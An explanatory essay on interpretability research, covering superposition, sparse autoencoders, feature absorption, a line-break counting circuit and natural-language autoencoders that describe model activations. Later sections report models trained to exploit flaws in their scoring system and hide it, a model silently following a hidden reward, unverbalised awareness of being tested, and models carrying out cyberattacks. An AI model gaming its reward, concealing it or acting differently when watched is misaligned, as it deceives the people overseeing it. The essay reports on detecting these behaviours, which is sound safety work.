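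The capacity also depends on the decoder. If at most two colours are active, the activity of the two neurons determines both strengths exactly, even though the simple decoder gets them wrong. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with two sparse features in a single neuron. The first feature can raise the neuron's activity and the second can lower it. Setting negative values to zero then recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and flipping the sign beforehand does the same for the second. A linear decoder can't explain more than half the variance of both.

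### How superposition differs from mixed selectivity

A label based on neuron 2's largest response would be "green", although blue lowers its activity as much as green raises it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) says that superposition typically produces mixed selectivity, though some neurons may still respond to a single feature.

But the mixing here is linear. For red and green, neuron 1's interaction term is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0, and neuron 2's is also zero. A linear readout of these neurons therefore can't compute exclusive-or, for the same reason it can't with pure neurons. Nonlinear mixed selectivity adds dimensions to a population, while superposition uses fewer dimensions than there are features. The table shows this for three on-or-off features, which give eight conditions.

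| Population | Neurons | Dimensions the conditions occupy |
|---|---|---|
| One pure neuron per feature | 3 | 3 |
| Three features in superposition | 2 | 2 |
| One pure neuron per feature, plus one for each combination of two or three | 7 | 7 |

The two kinds of mixing call for different remedies. If the neurons mix features linearly, a researcher can look for the original directions and label those instead. If a neuron responds to a combination of features, no change of axes will split that response into separate effects, because it isn't a sum of simpler responses. The researcher has to treat the combination itself as a feature, or find out which groupings it makes available to a readout.

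It can be hard to tell which situation applies, because a neuron that responds to several features is not enough to establish superposition. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that a rotation can make every neuron respond to several features even when the features' directions don't overlap, as with the rotated pair 5a + 5b and 5 + 5a − 5b.

Superposition would also make neuron labels hard to transfer between networks. Liu and colleagues considered two networks that represent the same n features but each mix them at random into m neurons. When m is much smaller than n, standard measures of similarity between the networks' activity are roughly m/n. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the similarity is only about 0.1, although the features are identical. Two networks that share fewer features could even look more alike than this pair if they had more neurons per feature.

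### Are learned features easier to label than neurons?

Sparse autoencoders try to undo the packing by rewriting a model's activity as a sum of a few learned features. The encoder calculates each feature's activation and turns negative values into zeros. If each feature's direction has length 1, training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

The second term pushes most activations to zero, and the constant λ sets how strongly.

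*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this method on a large model. Templeton's team trained autoencoders on activity from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity.

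To check whether the autoencoders had just rediscovered the model's neurons, the team compared a random subset of features from a million-feature autoencoder with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9% of the feature's variation.

They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Labels written by Claude 3 Opus predicted new activations significantly better for the features than for the neurons. They also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

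For a few features, Templeton and colleagues went well beyond the top examples. One feature fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It might have detected typos or Python errors, so they tried other inputs. The feature also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a typo in an English sentence. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. These tests support the label "errors in code" much better than a list of top examples would, and they support the use claim as well as the signal claim.

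Most features aren't studied this closely, and labels still fit weaker activations less well than strong ones. The strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. All four features that the team scored for specificity became less specific at weaker activations, even though the team had picked them because they were straightforward to interpret. They argue that the largest activations affect behaviour most, which is a fair reason to worry less about the weakest ones. They had more trouble measuring how often a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label.

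Other results make the advantage over neurons less certain. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

Selectivity also remains a poor guide to causal effect. *From Correlation to Cause* tested fifteen GPT-2 features that each responded to a name. The more selective features tended to have less effect on the answer (correlation −0.56), though the sample is small. Changing the prompts, for example by rewording them or using new names, substantially weakened the features' causal effects even where it didn't weaken their firing patterns.

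### Directions in monkey visual cortex

Changing the units can help with brain recordings too. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) analysed two sets of recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex. One has responses from 449 recording sites to 1,379 images of faces and objects, and the other has responses from 159 neurons in the face patch AM to 2,100 images of faces.

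They grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity across the population, and used the centre of each group as a direction in activity space. Then they tested how predictable each direction was:

1. Take the nine images that drive the direction or neuron most.
2. Choose two further images, only one of which also drives it strongly.
3. Have a program pick whichever of the two looks more like one of the nine.

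The program picked correctly more often for the directions than for single neurons. This advantage held when the team made the task harder by using images that produced less extreme responses, so it wasn't limited to the preferred stimuli. For one dataset, the directions seemed to correspond to things like faces, keyboard keys and round objects.

Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. They found a similar gap between directions and neurons in untrained artificial networks. The grouping method probably explains some of this gap. Images in the same group affect many neurons similarly, whereas a single neuron's top images only need to affect that neuron similarly, so it isn't surprising that the images in a group look more alike. The experiment also doesn't show whether other brain areas read out these directions.

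### The case that neurons were fine all along

Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's neuron labels in 2023, now thinks much of the field gave up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he wrote at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied some of the best-known evidence for superposition. One of its most famous neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

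Cammarata argues that weak tools and flaws in the network's architecture made its later layers look incoherent. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change to the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with up to trillions of parameters.

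testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises related work by Goodfire on language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Researchers could also sort each neuron's firings by context and by the apparent reason for firing, and most neurons needed only one such group.

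If these results hold up, superposition is a much smaller obstacle than most researchers assumed, and many neurons may not need replacing with learned features. But the post points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. A neuron might need one explanation on ordinary text and another on unusual prompts, just as the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT changed with the dataset. An interpretable neuron can also have a role that its label doesn't reveal, as the 10ab neuron does in the readout for exclusive-or.

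### A feature that stays silent when its label fits

Learned features can develop exceptions that neurons don't have. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues looked for features that detect a word's first letter. They found, for example, that a feature for words starting with S could fire on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. They called this "feature absorption" because the specific feature fires in place of the general one.

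The training objective explains why it happens. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along one direction, s, and "is the word short" along a perpendicular direction, u. The activity is s for "snake" and s + u for "short". An autoencoder could learn either of these pairs of features:

| Features learned | Activations for "snake" | Activations for "short" | Total activation for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
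| s and u | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| s and (s + u)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both pairs reconstruct the activity perfectly, but training favours the second because its total activation is lower. The encoder can keep the S feature silent on "short" by subtracting the activity along u from the activity along s. The model still represents the fact that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder has moved that information into a feature that anyone would label "the word short".

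A list of top-activating examples can't reveal this problem, because the exceptions are words on which the feature doesn't fire. Every word on the list would start with S, so the label would look perfect. Removing the S feature also wouldn't affect the model's ability to spell "short". An auditor who relied on a general feature for threats could similarly miss a kind of threat that had its own feature.

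Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't solve absorption. Shi and colleagues' survey lists absorption as a documented failure of these methods, along with feature splitting, in which several learned features divide up what the model represents as one.

Nonlinear mixed selectivity can produce the same effect. The neurons 10a, 10b and 10ab have activities of (10, 0, 0) when only a is present, (0, 10, 0) when only b is, and (10, 10, 10) when both are. Representing (10, 10, 10) takes a total feature activation of 30 with one feature per neuron, but only 17.3 with a single feature in the direction (1, 1, 1). An autoencoder trained on this population would therefore tend to learn a feature for each condition. The feature that looked like a detector of a would be inactive whenever b was present, even though neuron 10a responds to a with or without b.

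### Counting characters along a curve

Sometimes the individual features are fine, and what matters is how they fit together. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines have a fixed maximum width. The model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, which is hard because it receives tokens rather than characters and isn't told the width.

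First, the model tracks the number of characters in the current line by adding up the lengths of its tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found learned features that each respond to a range of counts, with neighbouring ranges overlapping. They compare these features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The features together cover the length of a line, much as place cells together cover a path.

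The average activity for each count is a point in activity space, and the points for successive counts form a smooth, twisted curve. The features correspond to stretches of this curve. The model represents the line's width on a similar curve.

Next, the model compares the count with the width. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that they line up at a particular distance from the end of the line. A simplified version with invented numbers puts both on a circle, at 3° per character. Let c be the current count and k the width. If a head rotates the count's point forward by d characters, the match between the two points is

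cos(3° · (k − c − d))

The match is perfect when d characters remain. For a width of 80 and a head with d = 10, the match is 1 at a count of 70, 0.87 at 60 and 0 at 40.

This head has the same limitation as a neuron at the peak of its tuning curve. It gives a match of 0.995 whether 8 or 12 characters remain, so its output doesn't distinguish them. A head with d = 40 gives −0.10 for 8 characters and 0.10 for 12. The real model combines several heads with different offsets to estimate the space left accurately. Its curve also twists through more than two dimensions, which helps separate neighbouring counts.

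Finally, the model computes whether the next word fits. It represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear readout can subtract the space from the length and predict a line break when the result is positive. If both quantities were added along the same direction, the readout couldn't distinguish an 8-character word with 5 characters left from a 5-character word with 8 left.

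Gurnee and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by editing the activity and observing how the model's predictions changed. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, much as a visual illusion disrupts a person's judgement of length.

A label such as "about 40 characters into the line" would be accurate for one of the counting features. A full set of such labels would even show that the model counts characters, but it would leave out the comparison with the width, which depends on the shape of the whole curve and on how the heads rotate it. The features still helped Gurnee and colleagues find the curve, and the team recommends combining the two approaches.

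### Describing a whole activation in words

A different approach is to give up on describing units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that turns a layer's entire activity on one token into a few short paragraphs. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

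1. The verbaliser receives the activity and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activity.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to get closer to the original.

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activity)

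A reconstructor that always gave the average activity would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can score well on this measure without being readable or even true. Early runs sometimes produced garbled text that gave better reconstructions. The team now first trains both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from this starting point. The later descriptions keep the style of these summaries, so some of their plausibility comes from Claude's guesses about what such a description should contain. To check for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems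 to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the answer was in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. That led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. It's hard to see how a researcher would have found this from the top-activating examples of a single feature.

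Editing a description can also test whether its content affects the model. In one experiment, a hidden instruction rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activity. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have done more than promote a word it contained. But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

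A similar edit to a rhyming couplet, which replaced a planned "rabbit" with a "mouse", worked only about half the time.

### Finding what a model doesn't say

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether a model represents that it is being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description for any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

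With 50 descriptions per response, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would still flag about 5% of responses, so the comparison with ordinary use matters. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same when the team made test prompts more realistic. These results suggest the method detects something real, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model represents being tested. On one evaluation, the method flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test.

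In another experiment, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved strangely. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with access to the descriptions could find the cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual quirks but not what connected them. But the choice of layer mattered a lot. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific quirks but not the scoring system.

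### How often are the descriptions false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false statements about the model's input text "at a substantial rate". For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description referred to a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, so a system can get much better at reconstruction without its descriptions containing fewer false statements.

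Statements about a passage's general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and most false statements were still related to the passage's subject. Deleting a true statement usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular statement was true.

Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Suppose half of all statements are true, and true ones recur at the next token 60% of the time and false ones 20%. A statement that recurs once would then have a 75% chance of being true. Further repetitions would raise that chance by less than this calculation suggests, because neighbouring tokens have similar activity and the verbaliser may make the same mistake about each.

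All these tests concern statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The more interesting statements are about the model itself, such as that it suspects it is being tested. Researchers can't check those against the text, so they have to use other evidence, as the team did with the training data in the Russian case.

The verbaliser is also a far more powerful readout than the linear ones that Fusi and colleagues preferred. It is an entire language model, so it may infer things that the activity only implies, a risk that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. A description can therefore be true of the activity without explaining well how the model's later layers use it.

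Descriptions can leave out important information too. At a score of 0.8, a fifth of the variance is missing from the reconstruction. In the population of 10a, 10b and 2ab, the direction that made exclusive-or possible accounted for only 0.5% of the variance, so a description could omit it and still score 0.995. A sparse autoencoder could also omit it, because it too aims to reconstruct as much of the variance as possible. Each description covers a single token, so it can't reveal the shape of a curve like the one in the line-break study. The team says the method currently provides no insight into the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses.

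The amount of computation required also limits the method. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical, and they use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then test in other ways.

### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's priorities have changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at different levels of abstraction.

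Much of the reason is urgency. Models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so bad behaviour is harder to catch by reading their output. Claude and other models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigators often need to know what a model was representing when it acted, and a complete account of its mechanisms would take too long.

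But the change also reflects how well the methods have worked. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its models in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar move. In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and other members of the team describe a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Both teams still study what goes on inside models, but their main goal is no longer a full list of labelled parts.
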